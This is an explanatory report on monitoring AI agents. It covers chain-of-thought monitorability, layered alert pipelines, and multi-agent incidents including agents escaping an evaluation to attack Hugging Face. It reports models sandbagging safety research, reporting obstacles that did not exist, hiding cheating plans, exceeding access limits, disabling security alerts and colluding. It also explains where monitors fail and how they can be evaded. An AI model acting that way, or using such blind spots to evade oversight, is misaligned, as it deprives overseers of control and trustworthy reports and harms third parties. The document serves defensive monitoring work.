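- **Model size.** A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the cost of making this swap a "monitorability tax". It trained each size only once, and the medium model was off the trend.

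Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped. Most of the benefit came from the agent's reasoning before it replied. An operator can save follow-up questions for transcripts that already look suspicious.

OpenAI has published most of the tests, and other teams have run them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found similar monitorability in DiffusionGemma and Gemma. But DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one public outcome-property test, so that test gave no result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests and one test of cheating. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that takes fewer resources, in which a general language model rates how legible and complete the reasoning is.

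### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Guan and colleagues argue that monitoring doesn't need complete faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation. Monitoring fails when the monitor can't fill in what is missing or can't understand what the model wrote.

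Korbak and colleagues cite several studies, the earliest from 2023, as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete records. In a newer example, OpenAI tested Astra by adding a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. A monitor reading one such transcript would have had little reason to suspect the patient's influence, which showed up only when OpenAI compared many answers with and without the opinion.

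Astra's wording could also mislead without being plainly false. When a coding task was impossible to complete honestly, it often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more often wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't assume this was deliberate concealment, but the softer wording made the cheating harder for the monitor to recognise.

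### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. In several tests the gap largely closed when both models wrote the same amount, but it persisted in the patient-opinion test and in a test of destructive actions. Reviewers who saw the full record also generally did worse on Astra, while those who saw only actions did better.

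Astra had also become much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Testers measure this by giving the model an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, and checking whether it complies.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% | OpenAI |
| Followed such an instruction in a separate test | 48% | 93% | UK AISI |
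| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | UK AISI |
| Sandbagging caught from reasoning after an instruction to hide it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.5 had scored only 1.7 per cent on the first measure. The title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* suggests that weak control had seemed a useful safeguard. But a model with more control over its reasoning isn't necessarily better at evading monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between control and monitorability depended on the type of instruction and the test.

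UK AISI provides the main outside check on these findings. It concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra does so. UK AISI had limited time, and warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the result.

OpenAI tested whether the model could evade monitoring, mostly by instructing it to misbehave. In one experiment it told Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack until OpenAI mentioned the monitor to Astra. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks, although nobody had told Astra to hide anything. A reviewer with the full record still caught them all.

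In another experiment, Astra had to secretly solve hard maths problems while programming, and the full-record reviewer always detected it. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk of evasion may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning. UK AISI's maths result suggests that the range of such misbehaviour is growing, since Astra can do far more without writing anything down. Sandbagging is already a serious gap, as the first layer of OpenAI's own monitoring system caught almost none of the deliberate errors that either model made on a multiple-choice test.

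OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain the increase in control, and fairly confident that nobody directly graded the reasoning to any significant extent. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument supports that worry, because each extra loop lets a model do more reasoning before it has to write anything.

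The decline also makes OpenAI's evidence of better behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write a new final turn with simulated tools. The reviewer flagged 34 of Astra's turns at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. Equal rates of misbehaviour would produce roughly these counts if the reviewer's recall on Astra were about half its recall on Sol. Astra also did better in tests that depended on actions. It never attacked the decoy server on its own initiative, while Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of runs. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but we can't tell how much from the flags.

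### Why punishing bad thoughts can hide them

If a monitor can recognise a plan to cheat, developers might want to penalise such plans during training. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a coding test and loses 1 point if the monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Cheating always passes the test, and honest work passes 30 per cent of the time.

| What the model does | Average reward |
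|---|---|
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 |

Training can penalize a model for writing down a plan to cheat. At first the model may always write down its plan, so honest work earns more reward and the penalty helps. If the model ever cheats without writing the plan down, it earns far more reward. Because of the penalty, the model then learns to leave the plan out, and it keeps cheating.

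In OpenAI's experiments, a penalty based on the monitor could produce more capable and better-behaved agents when training pressure was low, according to *CoT Monitoring*. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising bad thoughts didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent. The monitor then no longer catches the cheating that remains.

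To avoid this, developers can remove the reasoning from each training attempt before a grader model scores it. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the chain of thought. The separation is never complete, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning too. Engineers who use a reasoning monitor to find and repair flawed training tasks may also, over many training runs, favour models whose misbehaviour the monitor can't detect.

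Developers have also exposed reasoning to graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines such an error at OpenAI, where the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts in part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI found that its graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and that measured monitorability stayed fairly constant. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8 per cent of training episodes for three models, including Mythos.

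Redwood Research mostly agreed that the damage was probably small. But it pointed out that a model might mention a dangerous goal in one attempt in a thousand, lose reward only then, and learn to stop mentioning it. The general monitorability score would hardly change. The monitor might still catch harmful actions by such a model, but the developer would have lost an early warning about the model's goals. Redwood put the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3 per cent. Its reviewers read OpenAI's draft in advance and got OpenAI to add missing information, although parts of the case still rest on evidence that OpenAI hasn't published.

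### Why checking each action fails on long tasks

A filter that approves or blocks individual actions works reasonably well when an agent takes ten steps and stops at the first refusal. A long-running agent may take thousands of steps and keep trying after it is refused. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a 2 per cent chance of success, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.98^200).

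Longer tasks also trigger more false alarms. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000 will interrupt 86 per cent of harmless 2,000-action tasks. The operator will be tempted to loosen the filter, which makes repeated attempts to get past it more likely to succeed.

Even a perfect filter for single actions would miss harm that arises only from a combination of actions, such as when an agent opens a password file and uploads it much later. To recognise this, a monitor has to keep track of where the information came from and what the user wanted. Trajectory-level monitoring gives the reviewer the whole sequence so it can judge what the actions are leading to.

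### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways when a small group of staff used it. The company's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. About two months before the paper was published, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

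In one case, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to share results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's rules asked for a public submission. The model followed the contest's rules and went beyond the limits on its internet access to make the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

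In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. OpenAI says that the individual steps could look acceptable even though they together produced a result nobody would have approved. The model described what it was doing in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so a reviewer that read the whole transcript would have had clear evidence of intent.

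OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the incidents into new tests that resembled long, real tasks. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions as tasks went on, and trained this one to retain them better. It added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

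To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of tasks, the recall or the false positive rate. A replay can also differ from the original run, because the model may choose different actions and engineers can't always reconstruct the environment exactly.

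OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. In one, the model ran a tool with looser permissions than it needed. In another, it explored machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to access some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The low rating for that last case seems to depend on the command happening to fail. Operators who want to know what the monitor would miss next time should also score what the action would have done had it worked.

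OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards over the next several weeks. That is encouraging, but this is the company's own report, and it may not include incidents that its monitor failed to detect. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt users less often.

With Astra, OpenAI extended a similar monitor to customers using ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the Responses API, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It doesn't cover Astra in the older Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some Responses API requests have no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check these requests and alert the customer,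 but it can't join them into a trajectory or pause the conversation automatically.

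## Combining checks so that serious cases reach a person

A person who spends 20 minutes on each transcript can read 18 in a six-hour day. An operator may have a million turns a day to check, where a turn is everything an agent does between receiving a message and handing back control. No single check can select the right 18, because probes raise too many false alarms and reviewer models cost too much to run on everything. Operators therefore arrange checks in layers. A cheap check runs on every turn, more expensive checks run on what earlier ones pass on, and people review only what is left.

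### From a million turns to 88 alerts

Suppose 100 of the million turns are bad. A probe with 95 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false positive rate runs on every turn. The operator sends everything the probe flags, plus a random 5 per cent of the turns it doesn't flag, to a reviewer model with 90 per cent recall and a 0.5 per cent false positive rate. An investigating agent with 95 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false positive rate then examines whatever the reviewer flags.

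| Check | Turns it reads | Bad turns flagged | Harmless turns flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Reviewer model | 69,088 | 86 | 345 | 20% |
| Investigating agent | 431 | 81 | 7 | 92% |

Staff receive about 88 alerts a day, nearly all of them real. If the reviewer costs 1p a turn, the investigator £1 and the probe almost nothing, the operator pays about £1,120 a day. Running the reviewer on every turn would cost £10,000 a day, and the investigator £1 million.

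The layers reduce recall, because a bad turn reaches a person only if every check flags it. For turns that start at the probe, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 81 per cent. Adding a fourth check would remove more false alarms but also lose more real cases. Early checks can raise many false alarms because later checks remove them, but later checks can't recover a case that an early one misses.

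### What the random sample is for

The random sample is a poor way to catch bad turns. It accounts for about 49,000 of the turns the reviewer reads, or 71 per cent, and about five of the seven daily false alarms, but it catches only one confirmed bad turn every four or five days.

The sample is useful for estimating how much the probe misses. The probe misses five bad turns a day. The sample takes one unflagged turn in 20, so each bad turn in it represents about 20 that the probe missed. The reviewer and investigator together recognise only 85.5 per cent of the bad turns in the sample, so each one they confirm represents about 23.

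Estimates from so few finds are rough. If a month's sample produces six confirmed finds, the best estimate is that the probe missed 140 bad turns, but the 95 per cent range runs from about 50 to 300. More than a fifth of weeks will produce no finds. A large drop in recall is easier to see. If an update cut the probe's recall from 95 to 80 per cent, finds would rise from about 1.5 a week to six.

An operator can sample more heavily where misses are more likely or would do more damage. Suppose a tenth of the unflagged turns involve access to live systems, and these contain four of the five bad turns that the probe misses each day. Sampling 20 per cent of those turns and 2 per cent of the rest would find more than three times as many bad turns as sampling 5 per cent of all unflagged turns, with about a quarter less reading. Each bad turn found would then represent 5 in the first group or 50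 in the second, before allowing for later misses. If the operator is wrong about where the misses are, this plan does worse than even sampling.

In this example the reviewer misses 9 or 10 bad turns a day, more than the probe does, and the sample doesn't measure these misses. To measure them, the operator would have to send the investigator some of the turns that the reviewer had cleared. Investigating a random 5 per cent of those, about 3,400 turns a day, would cost three times as much as the rest of the system.

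### When the checks make the same mistakes

These figures assume that errors are independent, so the reviewer is wrong as often on turns the probe flagged as on any others. In practice, the probe and the reviewer can both mistake harmless security work for an attack. If the reviewer and the investigator each wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless turns that the probe had flagged, staff would receive about 205 false alarms a day instead of seven, and precision would fall from 92 to 28 per cent.

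A less obvious effect of shared blind spots is that they can hide the probe's misses from the operator. Suppose the reviewer can't recognise any of the five bad turns that the probe misses each day, perhaps because the agent wrote down almost none of its reasoning. The number of cases caught hardly changes, since the probe was already missing those turns. But the reviewer no longer finds any of them in the random sample, so the operator may conclude that the probe misses nothing.

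Having people read the sample directly doesn't solve this, because at five bad turns in 980,000, someone reading 50 unflagged turns a day would come across one about every eleven years. The operator needs checks that use other kinds of evidence, such as network logs, complaints, or comparisons between many similar tasks.

OpenAI's researchers found such a blind spot in GPT-6 Astra. When Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform and that its misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour. To measure the effect, the researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks. It completed about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements when they described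 the task as safety research, against 16 per cent when they described it as capabilities work. The cause is uncertain, but Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, suggests that the model may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly.

Checks with a common origin can also share blind spots. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, point out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor trained much like the agent may have similar standards for acceptable behaviour.

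Several checks may also read the same misleading explanation. The research group METR examined an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in which a monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50 per cent when it couldn't. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) suggests that a model's justifications for its actions can mislead the monitor. Though only one incident, this supports having at least one check that reads only the actions. Such a check may be increasingly necessary, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

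### OpenAI's four layers

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors for that evaluation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the much larger system it has built since, with layers numbered from 0 to 3.

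**Layer 0** consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible, even if this causes false alarms. The company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5 per cent of unflagged traffic to the next layer, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026).

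**Layer 1** is a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. OpenAI found that reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6, but says this was partly because it had optimised the instructions for Sol.

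**Layer 2** is an agent that investigates what the reviewer flagged. It can read the monitored agent's full history, check what an evaluation was for and run code in an isolated environment. A security investigator looks for cases that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox (an environment meant to contain the agent). A separate alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, even if nobody needs to act on it. Separating the two keeps curious but harmless cases from distracting the person on call from an escape.

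**Layer 3** compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* lists network logs, system telemetry and information from earlier incidents. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert someone, while alignment reviewers compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns. OpenAI uses this layer for sensitive work, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and its staff's use of the coding agent Codex. For other work, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly. Layer 3 is the best protection in the design against a shared blind spot, because a network log doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about itself. But Layer 3 examines only cases that the earlier layers pass on.

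The people who receive an alert can review the evidence, inspect the affected systems and contain the problem. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

OpenAI runs the checks asynchronously, so training doesn't wait for them. When a training example triggers a monitor, the company keeps the example and doesn't change its reward, to avoid teaching the model to hide misconduct. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the flags inform decisions about whether to continue, modify or pause a training run, so some indirect pressure to hide misconduct may remain.

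### Which work it covers, and when staff respond

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

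CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that, before the expansion, outside researchers estimated that OpenAI's monitors could check only 75 to 94 per cent of the activity of its internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. With that coverage, a system with the worked example's 81 per cent recall would catch 61 to 76 per cent of bad turns, assuming they are spread evenly across checked and unchecked activity.

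Monitoring a turn doesn't mean that anyone will respond to it at once.

| Workload | Where checking starts | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the most advanced models | Layer 1, the reviewer | At any hour |
| Internal Codex use | Layer 1, the reviewer | Paging is off |
| Other monitored work | Layer 0, the probes | Working hours |

The 5 per cent sample therefore doesn't apply to two of the most important kinds of traffic. The reviewer reads all of that traffic, so the operator needs to know what the reviewer misses. In the worked example, this was the question that took more resources to answer.

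Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people round the clock for every workload. A 40-hour working week covers only 24 per cent of all hours, so an alert from an evaluation on a Friday night may wait until Monday. The employee who gave Codex a task may notice trouble sooner, but may have left it running unattended.

When paging is on, the most serious alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. In September, a model in training reached the internet. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In a replay of July's events, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped.

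For both internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, OpenAI checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free space in its context window. It is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes and working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that a decision to stop a research job cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

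With these checks in place, an agent that misbehaved just after a check could continue for 30 minutes until the next one, 15 more minutes until the alert arrived and another 30 if nobody responded. An agent that acts every five seconds would take about 900 actions in those 75 minutes.

OpenAI's version for customers covers tool use by models above the critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. Business customers can have its alerts sent to their own security teams, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. If a small customer has no security team, the person who judges the alert may be the one who gave the agent its task.

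### What OpenAI's monitors have found

OpenAI's published findings from internal traffic mostly concern agents that went too far in trying to finish a task. According to AINews, by March 2026 an earlier system based on GPT-5.4 had reviewed tens of millions of coding-agent trajectories. The most common problems were bypassing restrictions, deception and hiding uncertainty, each in under 1 per cent of traffic. The system had found no scheming or sabotage in real use. Triage is still needed at these low rates, because 1 per cent of ten million trajectories is 100,000, far too many for people to read.

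AINews also reports that this system identified every incident that employees had reported, along with others they hadn't. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure the system's overall recall because it leaves out incidents that both missed. Diario TI notes that the October account doesn't include detection rates either.

In a more recent case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled some security alerts. The simplest protection is to send alerts through a channel that the agent can't change. The monitoring system can also send a test alert every few minutes, so that staff notice if the alerts stop.

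A long period without detections is weaker evidence that an AI system is behaving well than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. If a monitor with 81 per cent recall finds no cases of a particular failure in 30 days, that failure could still be happening as often as once every eight days (at 95 per cent confidence).

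### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, with monitors weaker than the models they watch. According to Diario TI's summary, the company's August 2026 risk report states that most high-risk internal use takes place where Anthropic monitors it, but gives no percentage. The system reviews only a random 0.2 per cent of some traffic, which included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. At that rate, if there were 100 bad transcripts, the chance of reviewing at least one would be only 18 per cent.

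METR found in October that human review at Anthropic ran days behind. In one case an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Slow review can still help the company find patterns and fix the model, but it can't stop an action in progress.

Google DeepMind's plan, published in June 2026, treats agents as possible insider threats, like employees who might misuse their access. It proposes measuring coverage, detection and response time. A prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks after the fact and became the basis for a live monitor of the company's Gemini Spark agent. Most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeager agents, not hostile intent. A DeepMind vice-president said part of the plan was in use, but the company hasn't specified which part. Diario TI found no published outside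 review.

Of the three companies, OpenAI has disclosed the most about how an alert reaches a person. DeepMind's measures would make the companies easier to compare, but none of them has published figures for all three measures.

### Deciding what is worth an alert

An alert is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring the case is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the case is real, *M* the cost of missing it and *A* the cost of a false alarm, the operator should alert someone when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which means

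*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

Suppose checking a case during the day costs £20 in staff time, while waking someone costs £200, including the cost of their poorer work the next day.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Alert if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a minor rule breach to the day's queue | £20 | £200 | 9% |
| Add a suspected data deletion to the queue | £20 | £2,000 | 1% |
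| Wake someone for a suspected data deletion | £200 | £2,000 | 9% |
| Wake someone for a suspected break-in | £200 | £200,000 | 0.1% |

The harm from not waking someone is limited to the damage they could have prevented before morning. If the agent has already deleted the data and stopped, the case can wait. An operator could give each level of a severity scale, such as OpenAI's 0 to 4, its own threshold.

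The formula only works with a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad examples gives a turn a score of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one turn in 10,000 is bad, the true odds are about 9 to 10,000, a probability of 0.09 per cent, which is too low to justify even adding a suspected deletion to the queue. In the worked example, the reviewer's flag raises the probability to 20 per cent and the investigator's raises it to 92 per cent, so the operator should apply the threshold after those checks.

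### Duplicates, queues and tired reviewers

An agent that keeps retrying a blocked login could set off 300 alerts in an hour. The monitoring software can combine alerts that share an agent, a target and a broken rule into one case with a running count, and alert staff again only if the severity rises or the agent reaches a new system. Combining alerts too broadly is dangerous. If one case holds all of an agent's alerts from a night, someone may close it after looking at the failed logins and miss the alert about a later upload of customer data.

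Even a modest number of alerts requires several people. Reviewing the worked example's 88 daily alerts at 20 minutes each takes 29 hours. If each person can review for six hours a day, the operator needs five people a day and about seven on the payroll to cover weekends. With the correlated false alarms described earlier, it would need about 22. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least 4.2 full-time staff (168 hours a week divided by 40), before holidays and illness.

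A team that is busy all the time will also respond slowly. If alerts arrive at random at a rate of *λ* an hour, and one person can clear *μ* an hour on average, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

(*λ*/*μ*) / (*μ* − *λ*).

If reviewers can handle three alerts an hour, the average wait is 20 minutes when 1.5 alerts arrive an hour and three hours when 2.7 arrive. Serious alerts therefore need their own queue, or reviewers with time to spare.

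Reviewers also make mistakes, and probably make more after a long run of false alarms. Someone who has dismissed 40 similar alerts may dismiss the next without reading it properly. If reviewers wrongly dismissed one real alert in ten, the worked example's recall would fall from 81 to 73 per cent. The operator can estimate this loss by adding known bad cases to the queue, and limit it by rotating reviewers and showing them the evidence before the monitor's verdict.

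When there are more alerts than staff can handle, the operator should decide in advance which ones to leave unread. It can drop the least serious first, record how many it dropped and read a random sample of them later. Otherwise staff will read alerts in the order they arrive, and a break-in may wait behind sixty minor rule breaches.

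## Monitoring groups of agents and linked accounts

A reviewer who checks alerts one at a time can judge each one correctly and still miss what they have in common. At the online shop, for example, an intake agent might read the customer's refund claim, a policy agent decide whether it qualifies, and a payment agent send the money. Each agent's transcript can look faultless even when the shop pays refunds it doesn't owe.

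### Failures that no single transcript shows

Errors can pass from agent to agent. If a customer writes that a parcel came late but the intake agent records that it never came, the policy agent will approve a refund for a lost parcel and the payment agent will pay it, both acting correctly on the information they received. In a chain of five agents that each independently introduce an error in 3 per cent of cases and never correct earlier ones, about 14 per cent of results will contain an error (1 − 0.97^5).

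Feedback loops can form even when no program makes an error. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen documented one between two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until a textbook about flies cost more than $23 million. An operator can look for loops among agents by measuring how many new messages each message prompts on average. At an average of 0.8, a burst of 100 messages shrinks to about 11 by the tenth round, while at 1.2 it grows to about 620.

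Congestion happens when many agents request the same resource at once. If 700 agents each retry a failed download every ten seconds, the server receives 70 requests a second and may never recover, even though each agent's log contains only a few sensible retries.

Collusion means that agents cooperate against their operator's interests. For example, a coding agent and the agent that reviews its code might approve each other's work without running the tests. They can do this without planning it, because training that rewards both for finished tasks can teach both to be lenient.

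People can also split misuse across accounts. Someone planning a phishing campaign might use one account to request a list of a company's managers, another to request a polite email about an overdue invoice and a third to request a login page in the company's colours. Each of these requests is ordinary on its own.

| Failure | What one transcript shows | What the group's records show |
|---|---|---|
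| Errors passed on | A reasonable step based on a wrong note | A final action that conflicts with the original request |
| Feedback loop | A reply to a message | More messages in every round |
| Congestion | A few retries | Many agents waiting for one service |
| Collusion | An approval | Two agents that approve each other's work far more often than others do |
| Misuse split across accounts | An ordinary request | Accounts that share cards, machines or wording |

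To see which agents are communicating, the operator can draw a graph with a dot for each agent and a line from agent A to agent B whenever B reads something that A wrote. The lines should cover both direct messages and notes in shared files. Agents that are supposed to work alone should have no lines between them, and an agent with lines to hundreds of others is probably coordinating them. This only works if each agent logs in under its own identity. If a thousand agents share one password, the server's log may show them as a single user.

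A simultaneous change in many agents' behaviour is another signal. Agents that make decisions independently will change their behaviour at different times, so if hundreds take up the same new activity within an hour, something has probably affected all of them. The cause could be a message from another agent, a software update or a broken tool, and someone has to find out which.

### Seven hundred agents and one host

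A hypothetical operator runs 20,000 agents a day, and on a normal day one agent in 1,000 contacts a certain file-hosting site. A monitor that flagged every such contact would flag 20 agents a day for nothing. Counting the agents is more useful. If each of *n* agents has a small probability *p* of contacting the site, the expected number is *np*, and an observed number *N* is

*z* = (*N* − *np*) / √(*np*)

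standard deviations above it. If 700 agents contact the site in one day, *z* is (700 − 20) / √20, or about 152. Any one of the 700 may look exactly like one of the usual 20.

If the agents acted independently, an alarm set at 40 agents would go off by chance about once in 50 years. An operator who watches 1,000 similar sites would get a false alarm about every 19 days. But agents often act together. If the operator gives each task to ten agents, and all ten go to the site at once, 40 or more will arrive on about one day in seven. Raising the threshold to 100 agents makes chance alarms about as rare as they were with independent agents. The alarm would still go off when the hundredth agent arrived, before the other 600.

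The baseline depends on where the agents run. If they have no permission to reach the internet, the expected number of contacts is zero, and a single contact is a breach. The operator also has to count contacts in the outgoing traffic of any shared server the agents have permission to use, because if they reach the site through that server, their own network logs may show only the server.

### The Hugging Face incident

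In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent ran in a separate sandbox without internet access, but all the agents could download software packages from one internal server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on the package server, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

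About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the benchmark (198 of 898) but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join in. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files.

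That is an average of about 58 messages per agent over five days, which is easy to overlook in transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. The server received about 14,000 a day, though agents should not have been leaving any messages there. The agents wrote many of them as folder names, so a monitor that read only file contents would have missed them.

The pattern of who gave work to whom would also have looked unusual. One agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and other agents passed those assignments on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that traced back to that agent. On 11 July, the agents changed direction together. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly.

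OpenAI's report gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Signal across agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file | Messages on a server meant for downloads |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed both this and the message board | Staff saw the coordination themselves |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board | Scanning of the internal network |
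| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic overloaded the server; OpenAI found that they had taken control of it and shut it down | Very heavy traffic and an unknown user account |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the evaluations; agents built a new board and reached the internet again | Many agents reading and writing in one place |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hundreds of agents turning to one company |
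| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible | |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems led staff to stop the evaluations | Unusual requests from the package server's accounts |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face | Credentials and a storage account in both companies' evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly | |

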